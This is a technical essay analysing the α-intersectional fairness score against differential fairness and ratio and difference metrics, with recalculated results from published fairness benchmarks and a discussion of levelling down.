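With only two groups, Suppes-Sen dominance ranks any two models whose order depends on the weight. In these cases, one model performs worse for both its worse-off group and its better-off group, so the other dominates it. The dominant model scores higher if the weight is close enough to 1, but the dominated model scores higher if the weight is low enough.

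Whether we should compare ranks depends on what people know about their own position. *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria* (Saposnik, 1988) showed that if people are uncertain which position they will hold and maximise expected utility, dominance by rank implies Pareto dominance. Someone who didn't know their age would choose model 4, but patients know their age, and the older ones have reason to object.

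The worst-off group can change in practice too. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested different instructions for a language model that detects toxic comments in six languages. With the original instruction, the model did worst on Amharic, with a balanced accuracy of 0.721. One new instruction raised this by 0.061, but the result for German fell slightly, within the range of chance, and became the lowest. The worst-off group's performance therefore rose by only 0.024.

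More generally, w can't rise by more than the gain of the group that was worst-off at the start, since the new minimum can't be higher than that group's new performance. Likewise, b can't fall by more than the loss of the group that was best-off at the start. If several groups are close to the top, harming one of them stops improving the score once the next becomes the best-off. Levelling down can then improve the score further only by harming them all.

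### Groups in the middle

With more than two groups, a model can have lower rates for both the worst-off and best-off groups and still be better for most people. Suppose four groups of equal size have true positive rates of 0.60, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.85 under one model, and 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.95 under another. The first model has the narrower gap and finds 79% of ill people overall, compared with 73% for the second. Neither model dominates the other by rank, but above α = 0.82 the corrected formula rates the second as fairer. A high weight therefore favours the model that misses more ill people, because its rate for the worst-off group is five percentage points higher.

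Measuring the gap by the variance across groups would take the middle groups into account, but the score would still reward levelling down, because the variance falls when any group above the average gets slightly worse. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) list six ways to summarise differences between groups. They separate those based on an extreme, such as the difference between the highest and lowest performance, from those based on overall variability, such as the variance.

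The difference form can reward levelling down because it gives the best-off group a negative coefficient. Apart from a constant, it ranks models by w − (1 − α)b, so the lowest position has a coefficient of 1, the middle positions 0 and the highest −(1 − α). Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss a rule, the geometric Gini, that gives every position a positive weight: 1 for the best-off, 2 for the next, 4 for the one after, and so on. Under such a rule, a loss at any position lowers the total.

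### Ruling out levelling down separately

No weight can stop the score from rewarding levelling down, so a separate condition has to rule it out. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equality between groups only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. (The text has "better off", but the argument only works with "worse off".) This check has to track each named group's own performance. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) constructs an example in which the best classifier that uses sex and age performs worse for one group than a classifier that uses neither.

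A weaker condition requires only that the total across all groups not fall. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* cites simulations in which fairness measures risked levelling down without a rule that total ad views could not fall. Meta's settlement had no such rule. Even with one, a group could lose views as long as other groups gained enough to make up for it.

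In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) instead apply the fairness score only to models that no other available model Pareto-dominates. To show why this is needed, they trained classifiers on three samples of employment data with an unfairness penalty of varying strength. In all three samples, the penalty led to models that could be replaced by another that did better for men, women or both and worse for neither. Their method minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses, which rules out dominated models, and adjusts the weights to get the best fairness score. But it uses training losses, so a model it selects could still be dominated on true positive rates.

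Removing dominated models also means that the choice of α matters in fewer cases. Suppose there are two groups and the same one is worst-off under every model. A model that is lower than another for both groups is dominated and removed, so of any two different models that remain, one has the higher w and the lower b. That model is better for the worst-off group and has the smaller gap. Every weight therefore selects the same model, the one that is best for the worst-off group. The weight can matter only if the worst-off group differs between models, as in models 3 and 4, or if there are more than two groups.

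## How do blended scores differ from ratio and difference metrics?

α-intersectional fairness (IFα) can rank models differently from ratio and difference metrics for two reasons. It counts the worst-off group's error as well as the gap, and it measures the gap by comparing the groups' errors, whereas differential fairness (DF) compares their performances. The choice between errors and performances matters even when the weight is 0, so DF isn't a special case of IFα, although Maheshwari and colleagues present it as one.

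### Three models compared

The table adds a fifth model to models 1 and 2, with true positive rates of 0.90 for the worst-off group and 0.98 for the best-off group. A higher number means a fairer model for the two ratios, and a lower number means a fairer model for every other metric.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 5 | Order, fairest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w and b | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.98 | |
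| Level (1 − w) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 5, 2, 1 |
| Difference (b − w) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 5, 1, 2 |
| Performance ratio (w/b) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 5, 1, 2 |
| DF | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 5, 1, 2 |
| Error ratio ((1 − b)/(1 − w)) | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1, 5, 2 |
| IFα at α = 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.730 | 0.625 | 1, 5, 2 |
| IFα at α = 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.604 | 0.450 | 1, 5, 2 |
| IFα at α = 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.477 | 0.275 | 5, 1, 2 |

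Model 5 beats model 2 on every row. Model 1 beats model 2 on every row except the level, because model 2's worst-off group performs better but its gap between groups is wider. IFα ranks model 2 above model 1 only when the weight on the worst-off group's performance exceeds 0.81.

Surprisingly, the metrics rank models 1 and 5 differently. Used as a screening test, model 5 misses 10 of every 100 ill people in its worst-off group and 2 in its best-off group, while model 1 misses 50 and 40. Model 5 therefore detects 30 more of every 100 ill people in its worst-off group than model 1 does in its best-off group. But the error ratio ranks model 1 ahead, because under model 1 an ill person in the worst-off group is only 1.25 times as likely to be missed as one in the best-off group, compared with five times under model 5.

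Under IFα, model 1 scores 0.20 + 0.30α and model 5 scores 0.80 − 0.70α, so they are equal at α = 0.6. Below that weight, replacing model 5 with model 1 would improve IFα but worsen both DF and the plain difference. A blended score that used the difference as its gap would put model 5 first at every weight, because model 5 has the better level and the smaller difference.

### Does a weight of 0 reproduce differential fairness?

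At α = 0, IFα can rank models differently from DF, as models 1 and 5 show, although Maheshwari and colleagues write that the two rank any set of models in the same order. The printed formula also departs from DF's order. At α = 0 it gives the three models 0.80, 0.14 and 0.20, so model 2 comes first, while DF puts it last.

Writing both measures in terms of the difference, d = b − w, shows where they part:

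DF = ln(1 + d/w)

corrected gap term = d/(1 − w)

DF divides the difference between groups by the worst-off group's performance, while the corrected gap term in IFα divides it by that group's error. As both groups improve, a ten-point difference therefore counts for less under DF and more under IFα.

| w and b | Difference | Performance ratio | DF | Corrected gap term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
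| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.85, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The National Physical Laboratory's test of police face recognition is a real example similar to the bottom row. At one setting, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. If performance is one minus the false positive rate, the women's score is 0.901 and the men's is 0.996. DF is 0.10, and the performance ratio of 0.90 would pass a threshold of 0.8. The corrected gap term is 0.96, because the software wrongly returned a candidate about 25 times as often for the women. Few people would call a 25-fold difference small, which is a good argument for comparing error rates when errors are rare and harmful.

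The two measures can disagree only if one model has both the higher w and the higher b. Suppose w rises by x and b by y. Maheshwari and colleagues give the condition under which DF does not get worse:

y × w ≤ x × b

The same condition for the error ratio is

y × (1 − w) ≤ x × (1 − b)

Because w is never higher than b, the second condition is harder to meet. Whenever the two metrics disagree, DF favours the model with the higher w and b, and the error ratio favours the other model. Between models 1 and 5, w rises by 40 points. DF improves if b rises by less than 48 points, and the error ratio improves only if b rises by less than 32. The actual rise is 38, so DF improves and the error ratio gets worse. An equal gain for both groups always falls between the two limits, so it improves DF, leaves the difference unchanged and makes the corrected gap term worse.

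The paper's claim about DF requires a different gap term, based on a ratio of performances. The term 1 − w/b would work because it rises whenever DF does, but Models 1 and 2 would then switch places at α = 0.50. The paper's worked example puts the switch at 0.81, which requires a ratio of errors.

### Levelling down under IFα and under differential fairness

Maheshwari and colleagues designed IFα to expose levelling down that DF misses, but at low weights it can overlook cases that DF catches. This can be seen in how many points the worst-off group can lose, for each point the best-off group loses, before the score gets worse. Under DF, that number is w/b for small changes.

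| Points the worst-off group can lose | Near model 1 | Near model 2 | Near model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| IFα at α = 0.50 | 0.77 | 2.03 | 3.33 |
| IFα at α = 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 2.00 |
| Weight above which IFα allows less than DF | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Near model 5, a one-point loss for the best-off group makes up for a loss of less than one point in the worst-off group under DF, and for more than three points under IFα at α = 0.5. Setting the two exchange rates equal gives the weight in the last row:

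α/(1 − α) = (b − w)/(w(1 − w)²)

The weight above which IFα is stricter than DF rises quickly as models get better, because the denominator contains the squared error. With performances of 0.95 and 0.96, that weight is about 0.81. So IFα offers the most protection, relative to DF, when models are mediocre, and much less when they are good.

### The arguments from scale and influence

One of the paper's three arguments for using a ratio instead of a difference concerns scale. It holds for a ratio of performances but not for the ratio of errors that IFα uses. The error-based term stays the same only when the errors keep their proportions. For example, whether two groups perform at 0.98 and 0.99 or at 0.80 and 0.90, the worst-off group has twice the errors of the other, so the gap term is 0.5.

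A measure can therefore be indifferent to the scale of successes or to the scale of failures, and someone has to decide which matters. For a scholarship that few applicants win, the chance of winning seems the natural thing to compare. For a cancer test, it is the chance of a missed cancer. The odds ratio avoids the decision by multiplying the two comparisons together:

(b/w) × (1 − w)/(1 − b)

This metric has the same size whichever outcome counts as success. Its values for models 1, 2 and 5 are 1.5, 10.2 and 5.4, so it also ranks model 1 first.

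Maheshwari and colleagues argue that, with a difference as the gap, the model with the better worst-off group would always win at α = 0.5. Models 1 and 2 are a counterexample. Since b can't exceed 1, the difference, b − w, can never exceed the level, 1 − w, which may be what they meant when they wrote that the level would dominate. But the larger term doesn't necessarily decide a comparison between models, because the result depends on how much each term changes from one model to another. The corrected gap term divides the difference by the level, so it can reach 1 at any level and tends to have more influence. Across models 1, 2 and 5, the level varies by 0.40, the difference by 0.22 and the corrected gap term by 0.66, so equal weights don't give the level and the gap equal influence with either form of the gap.

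### The four-fifths rule

The remaining argument for a ratio is that it matches the 80% rule, also known as the four-fifths rule. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), that rule compares the selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group with the rate for the group that has the highest one. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that an employer picks, qualified or not. It differs from a true positive rate, and one group can have a higher selection rate than another but a lower true positive rate.

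Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A but only 25 in group B. A perfect classifier selects exactly those people, so IFα is 0, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.5, which fails the rule. Now suppose 50 are qualified in each group and the classifier selects 50 from each. Everyone it selects from group A is qualified, but only half of those it selects from group B are. The selection rates are equal, so the classifier passes the rule, but its true positive rates are 1.00 for group A and 0.50 for group B, and IFα at α = 0.5 is 0.75.

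Measuring performance by the selection rate removes this mismatch, but IFα still compares errors. For example, selection rates of 0.05 and 0.10 fail the rule badly but give a corrected gap term of only 0.05.

The rule's legal standing has also weakened since 2023. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the rule, are unlawful and unconstitutional. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has been preparing to rescind them. The National Law Review reported projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White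 House for review. Agreement with the rule is therefore a weaker reason to choose a formula than it was when Maheshwari and colleagues wrote.

### The wider dispute over ratios and differences

Any two rates can be compared by their ratio or their difference. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, describe two standard measures that use the same selection rates. Demographic parity requires the difference between the rates to stay below a small tolerance, and disparate impact requires their ratio to be at least 0.8.

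The difference test commonly allows a gap of up to 0.1 between two groups' rates, while the ratio test allows a gap of up to a fifth of the higher rate. The ratio test is therefore stricter when the higher rate is below 0.5 and more lenient when it is above 0.5. For example, rates of 0.01 and 0.02 pass the difference test but fail the ratio test, while rates of 0.80 and 0.95 fail the difference test but pass the ratio test.

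Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues for ratios of risk, where a group's risk is its average cost, such as its error rate. Risks of 0.50 and 0.51 differ by 0.01, and so do risks of 0.01 and 0.02, but in the second pair one risk is twice the other. Epidemiologists already report relative risk for this reason, and a ratio of 1.5 means 50% more risk whether the underlying rate is one in a thousand or three in ten. A limit on the difference can also allow a large ratio. If the difference may be at most 0.01 and the lower risk is 0.001, the higher risk can be 11 times as large. A limit on the ratio does restrict the difference, and a limit of 1.25 keeps it to 0.20 or less.

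Than's argument about improvement applies to models 1 and 5. When both groups' errors fall, the difference may narrow just because there are fewer errors overall, while the ratio widens. Going from model 1 to model 5 cuts the worst-off group's errors by 80% and the best-off group's by 95%. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, but the worst-off group's relative risk grows from 1.25 to 5. This is the best defence of rating model 5 as less equal, as the error ratio does, and it seems right as a description of the gap. But it is not a reason to prefer model 1, and a blended score with a low weight ranks model 1 higher because of it.

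Strict ratio requirements also raise overall error. Than proves that if the lowest error a classifier can achieve for one group is above zero, keeping the other group's error close to it limits the classifier's overall performance. For example, if one group's error can't fall below 0.20 and the other's must be at least 0.8 times as large, the overall error is at least 0.16, however easy the second group's cases are. A rule that allows a difference of 0.10 would let the second group's error fall to 0.10. When both groups' error rates are below 0.5, a ratio requirement of 0.8 forces more levelling down than a tolerance of 0.1 on the difference.

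The main objection to ratios is that they become erratic when rates are near zero. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, found that all the ratio measures it examined grow very fast when few people get the positive outcome, and recommended difference measures. Ratios are also lopsided, because doubling one group's rate moves the ratio from 1 to 2, while doubling the other's moves it from 1 to 0.5. DF avoids this second problem by always dividing the higher rate by the lower one.

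Difference and ratio metrics both have trouble when rates are very small, but in opposite ways. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) points out that when a label is very rare, the difference is close to zero for any reasonable classifier, so it is uninformative. The paper also cites an earlier warning against ratio tests when one of the rates is very small.

Than concedes part of the objection, that chance fluctuations can produce a large ratio that means little when both risks are tiny. Than's second theorem therefore divides the higher risk by the lower one or by a floor, c, whichever is larger. With risks of 0.001 and 0.004 and a floor of 0.01, the ratio falls from 4 to 0.4. Than says in one place that differences penalise disparities too little at low risk and in another that they may overemphasise negligible ones. Either can happen, depending on how much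 harm each error does, which the formula can't determine.

A floor would suit IFα well. The gap term becomes

(b − w)/max(1 − w, c)

With c = 0.05, models 1, 2 and 5 keep their scores because their worst-off groups all have errors above the floor. Performances of 0.99 and 1.00, which would otherwise count as the widest possible gap, now give a score of 0.2. Two groups without errors give 0, so the formula no longer needs a special convention for that case. The score still rises with the larger error and falls with the smaller one, so the worst-off and best-off groups still determine it. Choosing c is a second moral choice, in addition to choosing the weight.

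### How often do the metrics disagree in practice?

Two studies from 2026 report numbers on how these metrics differ. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tested face recognition on a public collection of photographs and introduced a Fairness Disagreement Index. For each pair of metrics, the index averages how much the two differ in each group's score, scaled from 0 to 1, and in each group's rank. Zero means perfect agreement. Across five decision thresholds, the index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for a model called FaceNet and between 0.99 and 1.05 for one based on ArcFace. Alsayed concludes that the metrics conflict.

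The design doesn't support that conclusion very well. The collection has no demographic labels, so the groups are people whose names begin with A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z. In Alsayed's results for each group, accuracy, the false positive rate and the false negative rate all put the four groups in the same order. For those results, the index is about 0.91 if accuracy is left as it is, with higher being better, and about 0.02 if accuracy is reversed to match the two error rates. The published steps don't mention reversing it, so much of the reported disagreement could come from comparing a measure of success with measures of failure.

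*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) uses real outcomes in eight evaluations on seven data sources, with up to three classifiers each. It applies one fairness method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. The table gives the ratio and the difference in positive predictions before and after the method is applied.

| Data and classifier | Ratio | Difference |
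|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 0.64 → 0.96 | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| Lending Club loans, gradient boosting | 2.78 → 0.97 | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Lending Club loans, logistic regression | 1.83 → 0.99 | 0.018 → 0.019 |
| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.65 → 1.04 | 0.009 → 0.031 |

The ratio moves closer to 1 in all four cases, but the difference narrows in only two. Both measures improve on the law school data, where the initial difference is large. Only the ratio improves where the classifier rarely predicts the outcome, as the arithmetic would suggest. The choice of groups may explain part of the conflict on agricultural loans, because Narla's ratio compares partnerships with corporations, while the difference compares the two business types that are furthest apart. It can't explain all of it, because the rates for all business types lie between 16% and 19% after the change,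 so even the most extreme pair has a ratio of about 0.84.

Ratio and difference metrics measure the gap between groups' rates but not how high those rates are, as the Lending Club case shows. The classifier predicts which borrowers will default, so a positive prediction counts against them. Without a fairness constraint, gradient boosting flagged the lowest income quartile 2.78 times as often as the highest, with a difference of 0.024, which implies rates of roughly 3.75% and 1.35%. With the constraint, it flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, though only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. Narla notes that some of this rise comes from a different way of choosing thresholds, whose effect the study did not separate from that of the constraint.

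A score that includes the level should get worse in this case. If each flag counts as an error, the level rises from about 0.04 to 0.40 and the corrected gap term falls from 0.64 to about 0.045. At α = 0.75, IFα gets worse, from 0.19 to about 0.31. But at α = 0.5 it improves, from 0.34 to about 0.22, even though the classifier now flags the poorest borrowers ten times as often and the richest about thirty times as often. DF, calculated from the shares of borrowers the classifier doesn't flag, gets slightly worse, from about 0.025 to 0.03.

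## What did experiments with the score find?

The published error rates show that, in many experiments, fairness methods leave both the best-off and the worst-off groups with more errors than ordinary training does. Under the corrected formula, α-intersectional fairness (IFα) at α = 0.5 misses most of these cases. The published IFα scores seem to confirm the pattern, but they follow the formula as printed, without the correction.

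### The 2023 benchmark

*How to Capture Intersectional Fairness* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, May 2023) compared an ordinary classifier with three fairness methods on three datasets. The November revision, *Fair Without Leveling Down*, added a fourth method and a fourth dataset.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Attributes that define the groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photographs) | Whether the person is smiling | Sex, age, attractiveness, skin tone |
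| Twitter Hate Speech (about 32,000 English tweets) | Whether the tweet is hate speech | Age, race, gender, country |
| Numeracy (8,502 written answers) | Whether the writer is good with numbers | Gender, race, age, income |
| Anxiety (the same collection) | Whether the writer is anxious | Gender, race, age, income |

Each attribute has two values, so four attributes produce 16 narrow groups. Adding broader groups, such as all women, brings the total to 80. (The May version gives 63, because it calculates 4³ − 1 instead of 3⁴ − 1.)

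The ordinary or "unconstrained" classifier only tries to predict correctly. The four fairness methods work as follows:

- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to guess people's attributes from the first network's internal representation, and trains the first network to defeat it.
- FairGrad changes how much each group counts during training, depending on how fairly the model currently treats it.
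- INLP repeatedly trains a classifier to predict an attribute and then removes the information that this classifier relied on.
- Fair MixUp blends examples from different groups and penalises the model if its predictions change along the blend.

All five used the same architecture. A pre-trained encoder, BERT for text or ResNet18 for images, turned each example into a list of numbers, and a small network with three hidden layers learned to classify it. The encoders' weights stayed fixed. Maheshwari and colleagues averaged the results over five runs and estimated each group's rates from 1,000 bootstrap samples (random resamplings of the data). Both encoders were already old in 2023, so the results provide little evidence about current systems.

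### What happens as attributes are added

One experiment started with a single attribute and added the others one at a time. The worst-off group's results were likely to get worse, since splitting a group can only lower the lowest rate or leave it unchanged. The fairness methods' lead over the unconstrained model is more informative. In the November version, the best method's lead for the worst-off group on CelebA fell from 0.26 to 0.03.

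The May results show no such lead, even with one attribute. With one attribute on CelebA, the worst-off group's false positive rate was 0.17 for the unconstrained model and between 0.17 and 0.27 for the fairness methods. With four, it was 0.30 for the unconstrained model and 0.33 or 0.34 for the others. The pattern reversed for the true positive rate. FairGrad and the unconstrained model both had a rate of 0.78 with one attribute, but with four, FairGrad's was 0.52 and the unconstrained model's was 0.43.

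In both versions, fairness methods did little to reduce false positives for the worst-off group once there were many attributes. The size of the initial advantage depends heavily on the set-up, so 0.26 shouldn't be taken as typical. The smallest groups also have few examples, which makes their rates uncertain.

### The two versions used different formulas

The scores in the November tables fit the printed formula, which lacks a "1 −" and so counts a narrow gap as unfair. The May scores mostly fit the corrected formula, although the formula in the May text has a different mistake. The table compares the reported scores for the unconstrained model at α = 0.5 with what each formula gives. For the May rows, the best-off group's error is derived from the reported differential fairness (DF).

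| Version, data and rate | Best-off and worst-off error | Reported | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, CelebA, true positives | 0.090, 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| November, CelebA, true positives | 0.16, 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| May, Twitter, true positives | 0.045, 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| November, Twitter, true positives | 0.04, 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
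| November, CelebA, false positives | 0.08, 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The revision seems to have changed the calculation as well as the text. On Twitter, the unconstrained model's errors hardly changed between versions, but its score fell from 0.46 to 0.20. All twelve of the May scores for true positives are within 0.07 of the values the corrected formula gives and more than 0.1 away from those the printed formula gives. The May scores for false positives are less decisive on Numeracy and Twitter, where some fall between the two formulas' values.

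The small remaining differences probably arise because averaging a ratio over many runs and resamplings tends to give a slightly higher number than dividing one average by another. A higher ratio raises the score under the printed formula and lowers it under the corrected one. This fits the reported scores, which tend to be slightly above the printed formula's values in November and slightly below the corrected formula's values in May.

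### Recalculating the results

On CelebA, FairGrad has higher false positive rates than the unconstrained model for both the best-off group (0.14 against 0.08) and the worst-off group (0.39 against 0.36). The printed formula gives FairGrad the worse score, 0.37 against 0.29. But the corrected formula gives it 0.52 against 0.57, making it the fairest of the five methods. It ranks below the unconstrained model only when α exceeds about 0.82.

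The same result appears in the May version's published scores. FairGrad's false positive rates on CelebA were about 0.08 and 0.34, compared with 0.05 and 0.30 for the unconstrained model, but FairGrad's reported IFα was the lowest in the table, at 0.50 against 0.52. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but a score designed to expose levelling down should have risen.

The November tables contain more models that perform worse than the unconstrained one for both the best-off and worst-off groups. Each entry below gives the unconstrained model's figure, then the fairness method's, both calculated from rounded averages.

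| Data, rate and method | Best-off error | Worst-off error | DF | Corrected IFα at 0.5 | IFα gets worse when α is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, false positives, FairGrad | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.34 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Numeracy, false positives, INLP | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Numeracy, true positives, adversarial | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.60 |
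| Numeracy, true positives, Fair MixUp | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.46 | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Anxiety, true positives, Fair MixUp | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Twitter, true positives, INLP | 0.04 → 0.27 | 0.23 → 0.62 | 0.22 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Twitter, false positives, FairGrad | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.47 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.54 → 0.57 | any weight |

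DF gets worse in five of these seven cases. The corrected IFα gets worse in only two at α = 0.5, and in the same five as DF at α = 0.75. It gets worse in the remaining two only when α is at least 0.8, so at any α up to 0.75 it flags no case that DF doesn't.

The printed formula gets worse in all seven, which probably explains why the score looked so successful. But the formula isn't a usable alternative, because it treats a wider gap as fairer.

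The error rates themselves are still evidence that adversarial training can harm both groups. On Numeracy, it lowered the true positive rate from 0.87 to 0.81 for the best-off group and from 0.61 to 0.55 for the worst-off. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.70, so a check on overall performance would have missed these drops.

Even this evidence is uncertain, because most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. INLP's collapse on Twitter is a clear exception. The tables also give the best and worst rates without naming the groups, so some groups may have gained.

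Maheshwari and colleagues define levelling down more broadly than usual. They list INLP on Anxiety as an example, even though it raised the worst-off group's true positive rate from 0.47 to 0.51 while lowering the best-off group's from 0.77 to 0.76. Many people would welcome that trade-off between the groups.

### Generating more data for small groups

In 2024, Maheshwari and colleagues tested whether extra training data for small groups could prevent levelling down. Their Twitter data has 14,171 examples from men but only 3,277 from African American men under 45. This group has three "parent" groups, each defined by two of its three attributes: African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45. The method creates artificial examples for the small group by combining real ones from these parent groups.

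The method combines examples after encoding them, so it adds together lists of numbers rather than pieces of text or images. For positive examples it learns a weight for each parent, and for negative examples a weight for each feature. It chooses these weights by minimising a measure of how much the artificial examples differ from real ones in the small group and its parents. A classifier then trains on the real and artificial data together, with equal numbers from each group.

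The results only cover false positive rates. Each entry lists the unconstrained model first and the model with artificial data second. The reported scores follow the printed formula, which the appendix repeats.

| Data | Best-off error | Worst-off error | Balanced accuracy | Reported IFα at 0.5 | Corrected IFα at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.06 → 0.02 | 0.34 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
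| Numeracy | 0.21 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.39 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| Anxiety | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.51 → 0.35 | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.39 | 0.51 → 0.49 |
| Twitter | 0.18 → 0.06 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.46 → 0.27 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

False positives fell for both the best-off and worst-off groups on all four datasets, which is the opposite of levelling down. Yet under the corrected formula at α = 0.5, the model scores as less fair on two of the four, because the best-off group's errors fell by a larger proportion. On Twitter, they fell by two thirds, while the worst-off group's fell by about a fifth. DF and the corrected IFα at α = 0.75 both improve on all four datasets.

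Balanced accuracy, which also depends on true positives, gives a reason for caution about the gains, whichever formula is used. On CelebA it dropped by five points, so if the overall false positive rate fell, the true positive rate must have fallen by roughly ten points or more. On Twitter it stayed the same, so any overall drop in the false positive rate must have come with an equal drop in the share of hate speech found. The method may therefore have reduced false positives at the expense of more false negatives. INLP is a more extreme example. On Twitter it cut the worst-off group's false positive rate to 0.26, lower than the new method did, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.66.

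It isn't clear that the parent groups matter much either. Maheshwari and colleagues built examples for European American men under 45 from groups with the opposite attributes, such as African American women. The reported scores were almost as good as with the true parents, at 0.40 instead of 0.39 on Anxiety and 0.29 instead of 0.27 on Twitter. On CelebA, though, using the true parents helped more as the number of attributes grew.

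Recalculating the scores can't fully correct this study's results, because Maheshwari and colleagues also used IFα at α = 0.5 to choose each method's settings. If the selection code used the printed formula too, it would have favoured settings with few errors in the best-off group, and the corrected formula might have led to different models.

### Levelling down in image classifiers

Stronger evidence of levelling down comes from Zietlow and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments on CelebA compared each fairness method with its own baseline. Their appendix gives true positive rates for men and women, averaged over 13 tasks such as recognising glasses or a hat. The last two columns below show DF and the corrected IFα, calculated from those averages.

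| Method | Worst-off group (%) | Best-off group (%) | DF | When IFα gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding synthetic images to balance the data | 61.34 → 61.25 | 73.88 → 70.36 | 0.19 → 0.14 | α above 0.99 |
| Penalising the difference in true positive rates | 61.34 → 52.34 | 73.88 → 56.11 | 0.19 → 0.07 | α above 0.73 |
| Fair MixUp | 72.92 → 44.27 | 80.89 → 47.85 | 0.10 → 0.08 | α above 0.45 |
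| Separate classifiers on shared features | 57.09 → 66.05 | 72.29 → 75.61 | 0.24 → 0.14 | never |

Fair MixUp cut the gap between the groups from 8.0 to 3.6 points, but the share of positive cases the model found fell from about three quarters to less than half. This counts as an improvement under DF but not under the corrected score, IFα, at α = 0.5, which is what IFα's designers intended. At α = 0.75, the penalty method also doesn't count as an improvement under IFα, though only by a small margin.

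The first row is a purer case of levelling down, since the best-off group loses 3.5 points and the worst-off group gains nothing, but IFα does not detect it at any realistic weight. The score seems to work best when the losses are so large that anyone looking at the separate rates would notice them.

The last method leveled up on true positive rates, improving them for both groups, but leveled down on accuracy, which fell slightly from 89.5% to 88.9% for the worst-off group and from 93.7% to 93.0% for the best-off.

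### Why flexible models level down

Zietlow and colleagues explain their results by dividing a model's expected error into three parts. Noise comes from inconsistent labels, bias from a model too simple to fit the data, and variance from differences between the training examples and new ones. If N, B and V are a group's noise, bias and variance, the expected gap between groups 1 and 2 is

|(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

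A large image classifier can label every training picture correctly, so its noise and bias are close to zero. The groups then differ only in variance, and this difference appears only on new pictures. Both groups have an error rate of zero during training, so a rule requiring equal error rates has no effect. Methods that still narrow the gap on new pictures may do so by making the model worse overall, for example by adding the equivalent of random noise to its training.

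A result from Narla's study of decision thresholds fits this explanation. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, had fitted its training data on student performance perfectly. Choosing thresholds on that data to equalise positive predictions for male and female students increased the difference on new data from 0.235 to 0.363. Choosing them on a quarter of the training data held out from fitting reduced the difference to 0.007.

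The explanation also suggests that levelling down should be less common with simpler models and noisier data, where the model still makes errors on the training data that a method can move from one group to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly expect less levelling down when a model isn't flexible enough to treat groups differently.

### Does it happen with tabular data?

The largest test on tabular data (records such as loan applications and census forms) found that fairness methods shifted performance from the privileged group to the unprivileged group instead of levelling down. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight fairness methods to 44 tasks, which combined five datasets with four kinds of model. Depending on the method, the unprivileged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, and the privileged group's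 fell by a large amount in 25.0% to 62.5%. Methods that narrowed the gap more also tended to produce larger gains and losses.

This is good evidence that fairness methods don't inevitably cause levelling down. But Chen and colleagues measure benefits by true positive rates and selection rates. Both can rise simply because the model gives more people in a group a favourable prediction, including people who don't qualify. Accuracy for that group could still fall, as Tomar found on census data.

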